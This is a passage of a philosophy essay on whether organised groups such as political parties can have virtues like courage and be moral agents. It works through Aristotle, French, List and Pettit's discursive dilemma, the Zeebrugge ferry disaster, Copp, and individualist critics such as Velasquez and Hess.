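# Can a Group Be Courageous? Collective Virtue and Group Moral Agency

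## What it means to call a group courageous

Collective virtue is the idea that a group, and not only the people in it, can have character traits such as courage or honesty. Philosophers usually discuss it alongside group moral agency, the idea that a group can itself be morally responsible for what it does. People take both ideas for granted in ordinary talk. *A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) starts from two everyday remarks, one about the greed of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and one about the bravery of the Eighty-Second Airborne, a US Army division. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks can be literally true, and the disagreement is partly about what a virtue is and partly about what a group is.

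Suppose a political party adopts a platform that most voters dislike, because it believes the platform is right, and commentators call the party brave. This could be true because the delegates who voted for the platform were brave, each risking a seat or a career. But if they voted by secret ballot and most of them hold no office, they personally risked very little, while the party risked a heavy defeat. If the party was still brave, that must be because of something about the party itself. Or perhaps the claim is not true, and the commentators are speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a winter cruel.

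### Virtue

In its oldest sense, the word "virtue" covers more than character. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts as a virtue whatever puts a thing in good condition and makes it do its work well, so eyes and horses can have virtues. Groups uncontroversially have virtues of this sort. A political party that reliably wins elections, for example, is good at being a party. The dispute is over whether groups can also have virtues of character. Aristotle defines these as states concerned with choice that lie in a mean between two vices, where reason determines the mean as a person of practical wisdom would.

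He also sets three conditions for acting virtuously, rather than merely doing what a virtuous person would do. The agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. A party could fail any of these conditions. Its leaders might have misread the polls and thought the platform was popular. They might have adopted it because a consultant told them that a reputation for principle wins votes in the long run. Or the party might have held firm only because of who happened to be leader that year.

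Modern accounts keep most of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), Rosalind Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove describe a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways, and to accept certain considerations as reasons. On their account, a trader who deals fairly only because honesty pays is not honest. They allow that people have virtues to different degrees, but they think it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue because of one act, or even several similar acts, especially without knowing the reasons behind them. So one platform may show that the party did a brave thing, but it cannot establish that the party is brave. De Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, draws the same distinction for individuals, whom people judge both for each lie they tell and for being liars.

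Whether a group needs motives to be virtuous depends on which account of virtue we accept. On motive-based accounts, a virtuous agent does the right thing for the right reason. On results-based accounts, which de Rooij associates above all with the philosopher Julia Driver, a virtue is a trait that reliably brings about good ends, whatever the motive. De Rooij illustrates the appeal of results-based accounts with an example from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. A prosecutor may act out of malice, but what matters in court is that she reliably upholds the law and that the outcomes are fair. Results-based virtue is plainly easier for a group to have, because a party would need only a reliable tendency to do good in dangerous conditions, with no motive required.

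Neither De Rooij nor Miranda Fricker sees a need to choose one account for every virtue. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2010), Fricker suggests that kindness and compassion are mostly a matter of attitude, while vigilance and justice are mostly a matter of performance. Courage is hard to place in either category. People will call a lifeboat crew brave for going out in a storm without asking much about motives, but they would stop calling it brave if they learned that the crew went out to loot the wreck. This suggests that bad motives, at least, can rule out courage, which makes courage a harder test for groups than vigilance.

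### The parts of courage

Courage requires danger. In Book 3 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle ties courage in the strict sense to the prospect of death in battle, which would rule out political parties and most individual people. Few philosophers now read the word so narrowly. In Christine Swanton's theory, as Hursthouse and Pettigrove summarise it, courage is a response to threats to value, to status, or to the bonds between people. A party that may lose its seats, donors and allies faces threats of that kind.

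The agent must also take a certain attitude to the danger. Baddorf and McKay insist that courage involves a state directed at the danger, so behaving fearlessly near something dangerous is not enough. In *Book 3* Aristotle writes that the brave person fears the right things in the right way and faces them anyway, while someone who feared nothing, neither earthquakes nor waves, would be a sort of madman. Having the right attitude is the hardest part of courage for groups. A party can commission a forecast of the seats it will lose, discuss the forecast, and go ahead. It is disputed whether the party itself then has an attitude to the danger or has only produced documents that let people form attitudes. Baddorf and McKay concede that if courage means facing a fear one actually feels, groups may have only an analogue of it.

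Courage may also depend on the end that the agent serves. For Aristotle, the brave person endures for the sake of what is noble. Everyday usage is looser, and people often say that courage lets a desperado do more wicked things than he could if he were timid. Hursthouse and Pettigrove reply that the desperado has only fearlessness, which is raw material for a virtue, and lacks the practical wisdom to know what is worth doing. By that standard, a party that stakes its survival on persecuting a minority is daring but not courageous.

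Practical wisdom matters in deciding how much to risk as well as which end to pursue. A political party that sacrifices an election over a trivial clause in its programme has overvalued the clause, and is better described as rash than brave.

Finally, courage has to last. Aristotle observes that overconfident people wish for dangers beforehand but shrink back when they arrive, whereas brave people are quiet beforehand and keen in the moment of action. Political parties are vulnerable to this failing because members may applaud a bold platform at a conference months before the vote. Better evidence of a party's courage is that it keeps the policy when the polls are bad and its leaders could still quietly drop it.

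Courage is a settled disposition to face danger for a worthwhile end and to keep going once the danger is real, with a proper sense of the danger and good judgement about whether the end justifies it. Only the sense of danger seems, at first glance, like something a group might be unable to have. The rest concerns what a group decides and whether it sticks to the decision.

### Kinds of group

All this assumes that the party can make decisions, and some groups clearly cannot. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes aggregates from conglomerates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* illustrates aggregates with a mob or the crowd that forms around a car accident. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, so it can remain the same group while its members change. Baddorf and McKay use a similar notion of organised and structured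 groups that can survive the departure of at least some members. British Petroleum and the French government qualify, and so could an informal chess club that runs on unwritten norms, but two people going to the shop together do not. This report uses "organised group" for a group that has roles and ways of reaching decisions and can outlast some of its members, and "unstructured group" for a set of people with no shared way of deciding.

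The border is not sharp, and philosophers have argued over cases near it. Virginia Held imagined three pedestrians who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. They fail to agree on what to do, so they do nothing. Held concluded that the three, as a group, were morally responsible for failing to organise themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects her conclusion on the ground that all the blame can be divided among the three individuals. The same reasoning applies to praise. If bystanders pull a driver from a burning car, each of them is brave, and there is no obvious need to call the crowd brave as well. A political party, unlike a crowd of bystanders, has a constitution, offices and a history, so a question about its courage can be about more than its individual members.

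Even when a group is organised, people can mean different things by calling it virtuous. Fricker describes a jury under three aspects: as a number of individuals, as a collective that is not reducible to them, and as an institutional structure of rules and procedures. A juror who says afterwards that the jury was fair-minded may mean that enough of the jurors were fair-minded people, or that the jury as a body was. Fricker thinks either fact would make the remark true. "The jury is a just system" refers to the third aspect, because it is about trial by jury in general, whatever any particular twelve people do.

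On the individual reading, "the party was brave" is about the delegates, or enough of them. Summativism, the view that a group has a trait only if all or most of its members have it, rules out any other reading. On the collective reading, the sentence describes the party as a body, and it could still be true despite the secret ballot. A remark about structure would describe the rulebook, for instance a rule that members set the platform by vote and the leadership may not alter it before polling day. Such a rule could make brave decisions more likely without itself being brave. Much of the argument about group virtue is over whether the collective reading describes anything real, or whether it can always be reduced to facts about members and rules.

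### Two questions

An agent, as philosophers use the term here, represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of its representations. A dog is an agent. An organised group that meets these conditions in its own right is a group agent. A moral agent can also understand and respond to moral reasons, and so can fairly be held responsible. Most adults are moral agents, but dogs are not. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. The reverse may be true of groups. Anders Sandberg, in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, suggests that collective agents might be virtuous without being moral patients. We can think a political party once behaved well without thinking that dissolving it would wrong the party itself, as opposed to its members and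 voters.

Penalising a group does not show that it is a moral agent. The US Navy sometimes denies shore leave to all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several of them misbehaved. Joel Feinberg, who classified the kinds of collective responsibility in 1970, would call this liability without fault, because all the sailors are punished though no one supposes that the group did wrong. Calling a group a moral agent is a stronger claim, because it attributes the fault to the group itself.

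Whether a group can be a moral agent and whether it can have virtues are separate questions, but an answer to one limits the answers available to the other. On a motive-based account, a brave party faces danger because the cause is worth it. In doing so, it responds to a moral reason, which is most of what moral agency requires. So anyone who denies that groups can be moral agents must also give up this kind of group courage, and can keep only a results-based version or a figure of speech. Praise also connects the two questions. De Rooij notes that virtues are commonly thought to deserve praise, and that people do not earn praise for gifts they did not control, such as good eyesight. If a party's firmness comes entirely from a rule that its founders wrote and no one can now change, it is hard to see why the present party should get the credit.

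Moral agency makes it possible for a group to have virtues, but a group can be a moral agent without having any. A political party, for example, might be fully answerable for each of its decisions and still have no consistent character, because every new leader reverses the last one's course.

Baddorf and McKay doubt that groups have minds, or beliefs and desires strictly speaking, and they hold that at least one kind of moral blame does not fit groups at all. But they argue that groups can have virtues, because a group's dispositions can resemble human virtues closely enough in what they do and what they are directed at. If they are right, a party could be brave without being a full moral agent. It is hard to say, though, how close the resemblance must be. If it is loose, the group's "virtue" starts to look like the excellence of a well-made tool, but if it includes responding to moral reasons,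 the account requires moral agency after all.

### A short history

Plato, in the *Republic*, calls his ideal city brave because of one part of it, the soldiers who fight for it. Aristotle, in the *Politics*, holds that courage has the same form in a city as in a man, though he also thinks a city becomes good through the goodness of the citizens who share in governing it. The modern debate began with collective guilt after the Second World War, when Karl Jaspers and Hannah Arendt wrote about whether the German people were collectively responsible for Nazi crimes. In 1948 H. D. Lewis called the notion of collective responsibility barbarous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces much of the work of the 1970s and 1980s to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and to corporate scandals. In 1979 French argued that corporations can be moral persons. Group virtue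 drew sustained attention only from about 2003, when Donald Beggs published "The Idea of Group Moral Virtue"; Reza Lahroodi's work on the intellectual virtues of groups and Fricker's chapter followed within a decade. The subject is still active, and PhilEvents' *Collective Moral and Intellectual Virtues* lists a week-long summer course on it in Budapest in July 2026.

Byerly and Byerly (2016) point out in *Collective Virtue* that philosophers defending group virtue had taken for granted, and built on, results from the earlier literature on collective responsibility. A weak case for group agency would therefore weaken much of the case for group courage.

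## The case that organised groups are moral agents

Peter French began the modern argument in a 1979 article, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, and developed it in his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He asked what makes something people do at work an act of their company. His answer was the company's internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is a chart of offices that shows who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. Some of these rules concern procedure, and others require a decision to fit the company's existing policies.

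A political party has a structure of this kind too. Suppose its executive committee votes to back a tax on fuel. One member votes for the tax because she hopes to become a minister, and another because his faction told him to. But the party has a standing policy of cutting pollution, and the committee's papers recommend the tax on that ground. On French's account, the party backed the tax in order to cut pollution, whatever the members' own motives were. This matters for courage because it lets us examine the party's motive separately from those of its members.

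French also proposed a test based on how an organisation responds when it learns it has caused harm. If a company causes harm unintentionally, learns of it, and leaves the practice that caused it unchanged, people may hold the company responsible for the original harm as well. An organisation's response is usually easier to establish than its intentions.

French's structure identifies which decisions belong to the party, but showing that the party can have reasons at all takes a further argument. Without one, someone could accept all of this and still treat "the party's reason" as an administrative label, like "the party's address".

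### What a group must do to be an agent

The most influential argument of that sort comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set it out at length in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts with the usual definition of an agent as something that has representations and goals and acts under the guidance of both. This definition is not specific to groups and does not mention brains. It rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system and not by what the system is made of. On this view, a party believes it will lose seats if a forecast of lost seats changes what the party does in pursuit of its goals, as a belief would for a person.

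The definition is easy to meet. List accepts that even a thermostat can count as an agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on to reach it. He treats agency as a spectrum, with thermostats near the bottom and human beings far above them.

Some groups still fall short of agency. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who save a drowning child by forming a human chain. Pettit thinks there is no answer to what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, beyond a guess about what helpful individuals might come up with. Nothing organises these people to pursue a goal as circumstances change. By contrast, a political party or a church can replace its staff or meet a situation its founders never imagined and still have a settled way of working out what to do.

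Members keep such a group going by knowingly playing their parts, though Pettit adds that they need not do so willingly. Someone who takes a job to avoid starvation still helps to make up the company.

Treating organisations as agents also helps us predict them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for a common method of prediction. We ask what something in a given position ought to believe and want, assume it is roughly rational, and expect it to act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess computer, because tracing its circuits would take far too long. Dennett held that if the method works reliably on a system, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because having them involves nothing more. Deborah Tollefsen extended the idea to organisations in a 2002 article and in her 2015 book *Groups as Agents*. Economists take the stance when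 they model firms as seeking profit based on their beliefs about the market. Game theorists also took it when they modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players in the Cold War.

A sceptic will answer that treating groups as agents can be useful even if they aren't agents. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that people who ascribe attitudes to a group are indirectly ascribing them to its members, so that a determined working class is just a lot of determined workers. List replies with an argument from the philosophy of science. When scientists cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have some warrant for believing that it really has that property. People justify belief in physical forces this way. Social scientists, he argues, cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing agency to them. So we have some warrant for believing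 that firms and states are agents, though other considerations could still defeat it.

The argument depends mostly on the word "cannot". A journalist can predict what a committee of three will do by telephoning all three members. When a party has kept one policy through four leaders and a complete turnover of staff, an explanation that cites the party's aims is certainly shorter than one that cites its members, rules and habits. It is harder to show that the longer explanation could not replace the shorter one. List and Pettit's better-known argument does not depend on that claim. It concerns what happens when a group tries to form its opinions from those of its members.

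### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit later generalised it. Suppose a party's executive has three members, Ahmed, Brown and Costa. They have agreed to back the fuel tax if and only if it is right and the party can survive the losses the tax will bring.

| | Is the tax right? | Can the party survive? | Back the tax? |
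|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

Each member reasons well. But if the executive adopts the majority view in every column, the party holds that the tax is right, that it can survive the losses, and that it should not back the tax, which breaches its own rule. If a reporter asks why the party rejected the tax, the spokesperson has no good answer. The spokesperson cannot say that the tax was wrong or that it would have ruined the party, because the executive rejected both claims.

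The executive could avoid this by voting only on the conclusion, and the party would then reject the tax. Or it could vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows, and the party would then back the tax even though two of its three leaders oppose it.

Suppose the executive adds a third premise, that no milder policy would achieve the same result, and each member doubts a different premise. The party then accepts a policy that every member rejects.

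| | Is the tax right? | Can the party survive? | Is there no milder option? | Back the tax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

Now the premises commit the party to a policy that every member of its executive rejects. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a case with the same pattern, in which the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. One majority agrees that the danger is serious, another that the guard would work, and a third that everyone can bear the loss of pay, but no worker supports giving up the rise.

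If the party follows its premises and campaigns for the tax, it takes a serious risk for a policy it has judged to be right, even though no one on the executive chose that risk. If this is courage, summativists will have trouble attributing it to individual members.

Parties do not usually vote on such questions all at once, but List and Pettit point out that the problem can build up over months. A party might vote by majority to promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes bear on that decision, and the majority in September may not like what they imply.

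### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved in the same paper that a large class of rules fails in the same way. They consider a group of at least two people who must judge two independent propositions, such as "the tax is right" and "the party can survive", along with the conjunction of the two and the denial of that conjunction. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both), and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever on the list follows from the rest). They ask for a voting procedure that meets three conditions:

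- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no procedure meeting all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

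The original three-member executive, with two premises, is enough to show why. Two members accept that the tax is right, two accept that the party can survive, and two (Brown and Costa) deny that both are true. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can count, and that it must count in the same way for every proposition. Each of these three propositions has two supporters, so the party must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the tax is right and the party can survive, since it has not accepted the denial. This implies that the tax is right, which the party has declined to accept.

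The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members. List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. In a group with an even number of members, a tie between the conjunction and its denial is enough to produce the same problem.

A group that wants coherent opinions must therefore give something up, and List and Pettit describe how groups do it.

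| What the group gives up | What it does instead | Result for Ahmed, Brown and Costa |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Discusses until opinions line up | Majority voting works if the discussion succeeds |
| Anonymity | Lets one person decide | The party thinks whatever Ahmed, say, thinks |
| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and derives the rest | The party backs the tax |
| Completeness | Adopts only what a large majority supports | The party has no view on anything |

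Members line up, in the sense used in the first row, if they can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. When the number of members is odd, the majority view is then the same as the view of the person in the middle, so it is as coherent as that person's view. As for the last row, a group that votes on three linked propositions can guarantee consistency by requiring a majority of more than two thirds. In a group of three this means unanimity, which our executive does not reach on any proposition.

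A group could also give up consistency or deductive closure, but List and Pettit find this unattractive because the resulting opinions could hardly guide action.

Voting on the premises is the neatest solution in theory, but members have to agree on which propositions are the premises. Brown might be surer that the party should reject the tax than he is of any of the reasons. He could then argue from the unanimous rejection in the second table that one of the premises is false.

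### Whether the group has a mind of its own

Pettit concludes that groups which solve this problem have minds of their own. His preferred solution in *Five elements of group agency* is a straw vote. The members vote on each issue as it arises and check the result against what the group has already decided. If the result conflicts with earlier decisions, they identify the smallest set of clashing votes and discuss which one to drop. Whichever they drop, the group ends up with a view that a majority of its members voted against. No formula determines which to drop, so Pettit describes the outcome as an innovative choice by the group.

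The theorem on its own supports less than this. It does not show that any actual group's opinions differ from those of its members, and in many groups they match. One way to avoid the impossibility result is to have a dictator, and Pettit allows that we might describe such a "group agent" as a single person who has recruited many helpers. Nor does the theorem show that group opinions are independent of individual ones. If we know everything that Ahmed, Brown and Costa think, and the rule they use, we can work out what the party thinks, though we cannot work out its view on each proposition from their views on that proposition alone. When the rule is to vote on the premises, a spreadsheet, which nobody thinks has a mind, could work out the party's opinions.

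The strongest support for Pettit's conclusion is that an executive can notice a conflict in its record, treat it as a problem and repair it, which a spreadsheet does not do. Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, reconstructs Pettit's view along these lines. A person reasons by reflecting on her own beliefs, asking for instance whether two of them are consistent, and changing one if they are not. A group that uses straw votes can do the same. Townsend objects that this describes poorly how both people and groups make up their minds, because it makes thinkers sound like supervisors of their own mental processes. He prefers an account based on the work of the philosopher Richard Moran, and he thinks groups could fit that one too, so his objection leaves room for group minds.

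*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* points out that Pettit's account relies on certain groups coming under overwhelming pressure to put collective rationality ahead of their members' views. This seems right for a court, which must publish its reasons and follow its precedents, but it is less clearly right for political parties. Some have promised lower taxes and higher spending in the same manifesto and won the election. A party that never resolves such conflicts has a weaker claim to be an agent on Pettit's account, so parties may qualify to different degrees, and the same party may qualify more in some years than in others.

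### Whether a group can be fit to be held responsible

An agent need not be a moral agent. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible". The agent must face a choice in which it could do right or wrong, have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. List later divided these requirements differently, into moral agency, relevant information and free choice, and he treats these three as jointly sufficient.

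Our party faces a choice of the right kind. It could back the tax or not, and the tax will help some people and hurt others.

Judging the options takes evidence and a capacity for moral judgment. A party can easily get evidence, since it can commission studies of what the tax would do to rural drivers more readily than most individuals could. For moral judgment, the executive put "Is the tax right?" on its agenda, voted on it, and made its decision depend on the answer. List sees no reason why organisations could not have such procedures, though he adds that whether a given organisation has them depends on its design. A party whose executive only asked whether a policy would win votes would fail the condition. One may object that the members supply all the understanding of what "right" means and the party only counts their votes. Those who hold that moral understanding requires feeling will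 press this objection. List and Pettit's reply has to be functionalist again, that a judgment is whatever plays the role of a judgment in guiding what the agent does.

Control is the most difficult of the three. Everything a party does is done by some person on its behalf, so the party can seem to have no control of its own. List requires that the group had real alternatives, as a company does when its board considers a safer course and rejects it, and that the group's own decision made the difference to what happened. Suppose the party prints leaflets in favour of the tax. If Brown's assistant had been ill, someone else would have ordered the leaflets, but if the executive had decided against the tax, no one would have. The party's decision therefore explains why the leaflets exist better than the assistant's does.

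List compares the relation between a group and its members to that between a person and her brain. A person's actions depend entirely on her visual cortex, cerebellum and muscles, but none of these is the agent of her actions. Party members, unlike a cerebellum, are agents themselves. List replies that if some hypothetical agent took over the work of the cerebellum, the person's actions would still be hers. That is plausible for a well-behaved substitute, but less so for one that knew what the person was about to do and could have refused, which is the position of most party officials. List accepts that members can share the blame for what the group does if they carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation badly, but he claims that their shares need not add up to the group's blame.

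Pettit reaches the same conclusion from conversation. *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that corporations are conversable agents, meaning that others can reach them and engage them in speech, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, so corporations are too. *Five elements of group agency* develops the idea by comparing a person with a political party. A person who says he wants a tax and then acts otherwise might say that he had misread his own feelings. A party whose authorised spokesperson announces that it backs the tax does not have this excuse, because the announcement settles the party's position. If the party also pledges its support, it gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. Other people can then rely on the pledge and complain to the party if it fails them.

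### Responsibility gaps and the Herald of Free Enterprise

Much of the interest in group moral agency comes from disasters. In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized just outside the harbour, killing almost two hundred people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and nobody on the bridge could see whether they were shut. Captains had already asked the company, Townsend Thoresen, for warning lights, but managers had dismissed the request. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. Yet List, following Pettit, recounts that no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Under the law, the organisation's sloppiness could count only if an individual was liable.

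A case like this can leave a responsibility gap, in which the blame that individuals deserve falls well short of what the harm seems to call for. If the company is a moral agent, it can bear the remaining blame. Joel Feinberg's earlier classification of collective responsibility allows for this, since it includes fault that belongs to the group and does not divide among its members. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this type has caused far more debate than the others.

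List defends group responsibility, but he rejects as invalid the argument that groups must be responsible because gaps are bad and only group responsibility can close them. Morality may simply contain gaps. He imagines a stampede after an unusual number of pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre. People are hurt, but the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong. No one is to blame, and it would be silly to invent a culprit. An individualist can likewise say that no one is to blame for whatever part of the ferry disaster remains once each person has received a fair share of blame. List credits Hein Duijf with a more careful version of the argument, in which a gap is a sign that our theory of responsibility needs revising. We might recognise groups as responsible, but we might instead judge individuals by stricter standards or decide that the gap was never there.

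The stricter standard is quite plausible in the ferry case, because the inquiry found fault with particular crew members, and particular managers dismissed the captains' request. Perhaps the law was too lenient with the managers. French's test strengthens the case for also blaming the company, which had heard about the danger and did not change its practice. So the disaster does not prove that Townsend Thoresen was a moral agent, but it shows what is at stake in whether such companies are.

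List also uses the case to propose that a powerful organisation should have to show that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible before it gets a licence to operate where mistakes can kill. If the ferry company had no such procedures, it should never have had permission to carry passengers.

### Groups that err when no member does

David Copp argued for group agents directly from morality. In articles published in 2006 and 2007, he defended the "collective moral autonomy thesis", which holds that a group can have a duty, or deserve blame, when no member has a corresponding duty or deserves corresponding blame. If he is right, the duty or blame in such cases must belong to the group, because it doesn't belong to any member.

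One of his cases, about a university committee that decides on tenure, draws on the discursive dilemma. A similar argument applies to our executive with three premises. Suppose the tax is right, the party can survive it, and there is no milder option. The executive votes only on the conclusion and unanimously rejects the tax. Each member has studied the evidence carefully and made one excusable mistake, so no one is blameworthy. But a majority was right about each premise, and the party still rejected the policy those premises required, so the error seems to belong to the party alone.

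Copp also argues that a group can have a duty all things considered while its members have only weaker duties that other considerations override. Suppose only a party's general secretary can release a report that will embarrass the party, and someone has threatened to harm her son if she does. The party may have a duty to publish the report even though she ought to protect her son by withholding it.

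Kirk Ludwig and Seumas Miller both replied in 2007. Ludwig generally holds that sentences about what a group does are really about what its members do together, so they give us no reason to believe in an extra agent. In *Against the collective moral autonomy thesis* (2007), Miller likewise keeps responsibility with individuals, but he argues that they can hold it jointly, each responsible along with the others for what they bring about together.

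The executive's members chose to vote on the conclusion alone. On this view, if they heard one another's reasons, they share a fault, because they could have noticed that a majority accepted each premise and should have stopped to think. If they had no way of finding out, it is not clear that the party could have found out either, and what we call the party's error may be bad luck. A similar reply applies to the general secretary's case. Either someone else in the party should have taken over from her, or no one could act for the party, in which case it is odd to insist that the party still ought to have acted.

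These replies seem to me strong against the particular cases, but they do not show that no case could work. Copp (2012) answered both critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis*. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends Copp's position as a modest one. He argues that it involves a weak sort of autonomy, which we can accept without giving up either explaining social events through individuals or our ordinary judgments about individual responsibility. If he is right, Copp's position could be correct without establishing that groups have minds of their own in Pettit's sense.

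How often we need to hold a group itself responsible also depends on how often blaming individuals is not enough, and this depends on the test for blaming individuals. Suppose a party conference adopts a cruel policy by 600 votes to 400. No delegate could have changed the result alone. If people are responsible only for what they could have changed, none of the 600 who voted for the policy is responsible, which is hard to believe. List mentions a better test from the law on causation, under which a person contributes to a result if her act is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been enough to produce it. Any 501 of the votes in favour would have been enough, and each vote in favour is a necessary part of some such set, so all 600 delegates contributed.

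Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees build this test into their 2012 account of responsibility, adding that the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. In a 2011 article, they accept that committees can produce outcomes for which no member is responsible, which they call responsibility voids. But on their account, a void requires every contributor to have had an excuse, which should be much rarer than a lack of decisive votes. In a 2018 article, they contrast voids with fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome and no one is responsible for all of it.

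The same test makes the three-premise executive a weaker example of a gap than it first appears. List uses a court with the same pattern of votes to show that a group can reach a verdict that none of its members voted for. But every premise in the executive's vote passed by two to one. If Ahmed had switched either of her yes votes to no, the party would not have backed the tax, and the same is true of Brown and Costa. All three made a difference to the outcome and could have foreseen it once the rule was in place. They might have an excuse, because they answered each question honestly and the alternative was to misreport their beliefs to get the result they wanted.

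## The case that only individuals are moral agents

If every member of a party's executive contributed to a bad decision and could have foreseen it, an individualist will say that all the blame belongs to them and none to the party. People often confuse three objections to blaming the party. The first is that groups are not agents at all, so "the party backed the tax" is shorthand for a claim about people. The second is that groups are agents, roughly as dogs are, but cannot be morally responsible. The third is that blaming groups does harm, whether or not they are moral agents.

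These claims need separate arguments. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unemotional corporation* points out that even if companies are not persons, we could justify convicting them because convictions deter, and even if they are persons, we could refuse to convict them to spare their innocent staff and shareholders. Only the two claims about agency bear directly on group courage. If blaming companies hurts their cleaners, that may be a reason to stop blaming companies, but it is not a reason to think that a group cannot be brave.

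### Acts that originate in a person

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has defended the individualist position since 1983. He holds that an agent is responsible for a deliberate act only if the act originates in that agent, meaning that the same being forms the plan and carries it out by moving a body it directly controls. A company can do neither, in his view, because it has no mind and no body. If a company dumps waste in a river, Velasquez holds only the people who planned the dumping and the people who drove the trucks responsible.

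In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez attacks a common argument for corporate agents, which holds that because no single employee builds a car, the builder must be something other than the employees. He replies that this commits the fallacy of division by assuming that if the company were only its employees, whatever is true of the company would be true of each of them. A pile of bricks can weigh a tonne though no brick does, yet the pile is still only bricks. He also argues that companies have only "as if" intentions, as a dry lawn is "thirsty", and that no set of procedures can turn an "as if" intention into a real one.

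The point about bricks is fair, but it does not affect philosophers who think a group is an agent because of how it works. The claim about "as if" intentions does affect them, but it depends on Velasquez's view that a real intention must belong to a unified conscious mind, which functionalists reject.

The requirement of a body seems weaker. The three-premise executive's votes commit the party to a tax that every member opposes. The press officer who announces the policy plans the announcement and moves her own lips, so the announcement originates in her, though she is one of the people least likely to be blamed. Velasquez treats negligence separately, and he could say that the executive's members voted negligently. But much of what people blame companies for, including the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, is negligence, which his main argument does not cover.

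Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, also calls corporate moral agency a fallacy. In earlier work he praised Velasquez's criticisms but offered a simpler one, that companies lack autonomy. Even if a company could have intentions, they would not be its own in the way responsibility requires. This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Velasquez's, because a dog may also lack autonomy and still be an agent.

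The fullest reply is Kendy Hess's *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), which addresses the complaint that companies are puppets controlled by other people. She argues that a company acts freely when its conduct comes from its own beliefs and goals and it can adjust that conduct in response to reasons. These beliefs and goals are commitments that build up through what its members do. Members adopt some of them openly, while others emerge from many separate decisions or from workplace habits. Members need not intend to follow these commitments or even know about them, as long as they would have acted differently if the commitments did not exist.

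Suppose a company with good environmental habits changes its methods and starts to cause damage. Records of the damage pile up, employees respond piecemeal to the costs, and the company gradually returns to better practice, perhaps without anyone having planned it. Hess counts this as the company discovering and correcting a problem. If one employee notices the damage and does nothing, the company has not discovered it. Hess also allows that someone could impose a belief on a company against its existing commitments, which she compares to brainwashing. She thinks this would be extremely unusual, because even a new chief executive has to accommodate the way the company already works.

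Hess makes a good case that no single person controls a company. Rönnegard could reply that its members control it together, since all of its commitments come from things they did. It is not obvious why that should count against the company's agency. A person's character also comes from things she did not choose, such as her upbringing, and most philosophers do not conclude that those things control her. The better objection is that a company's members, unlike the causes of a person's character, can answer for what they did, so we may not need the company to answer as well.

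### Joint action without a joint agent

Velasquez describes what groups lack, but an individualist also has to explain claims that a party did something. Seumas Miller and Kirk Ludwig offer the most developed explanations.

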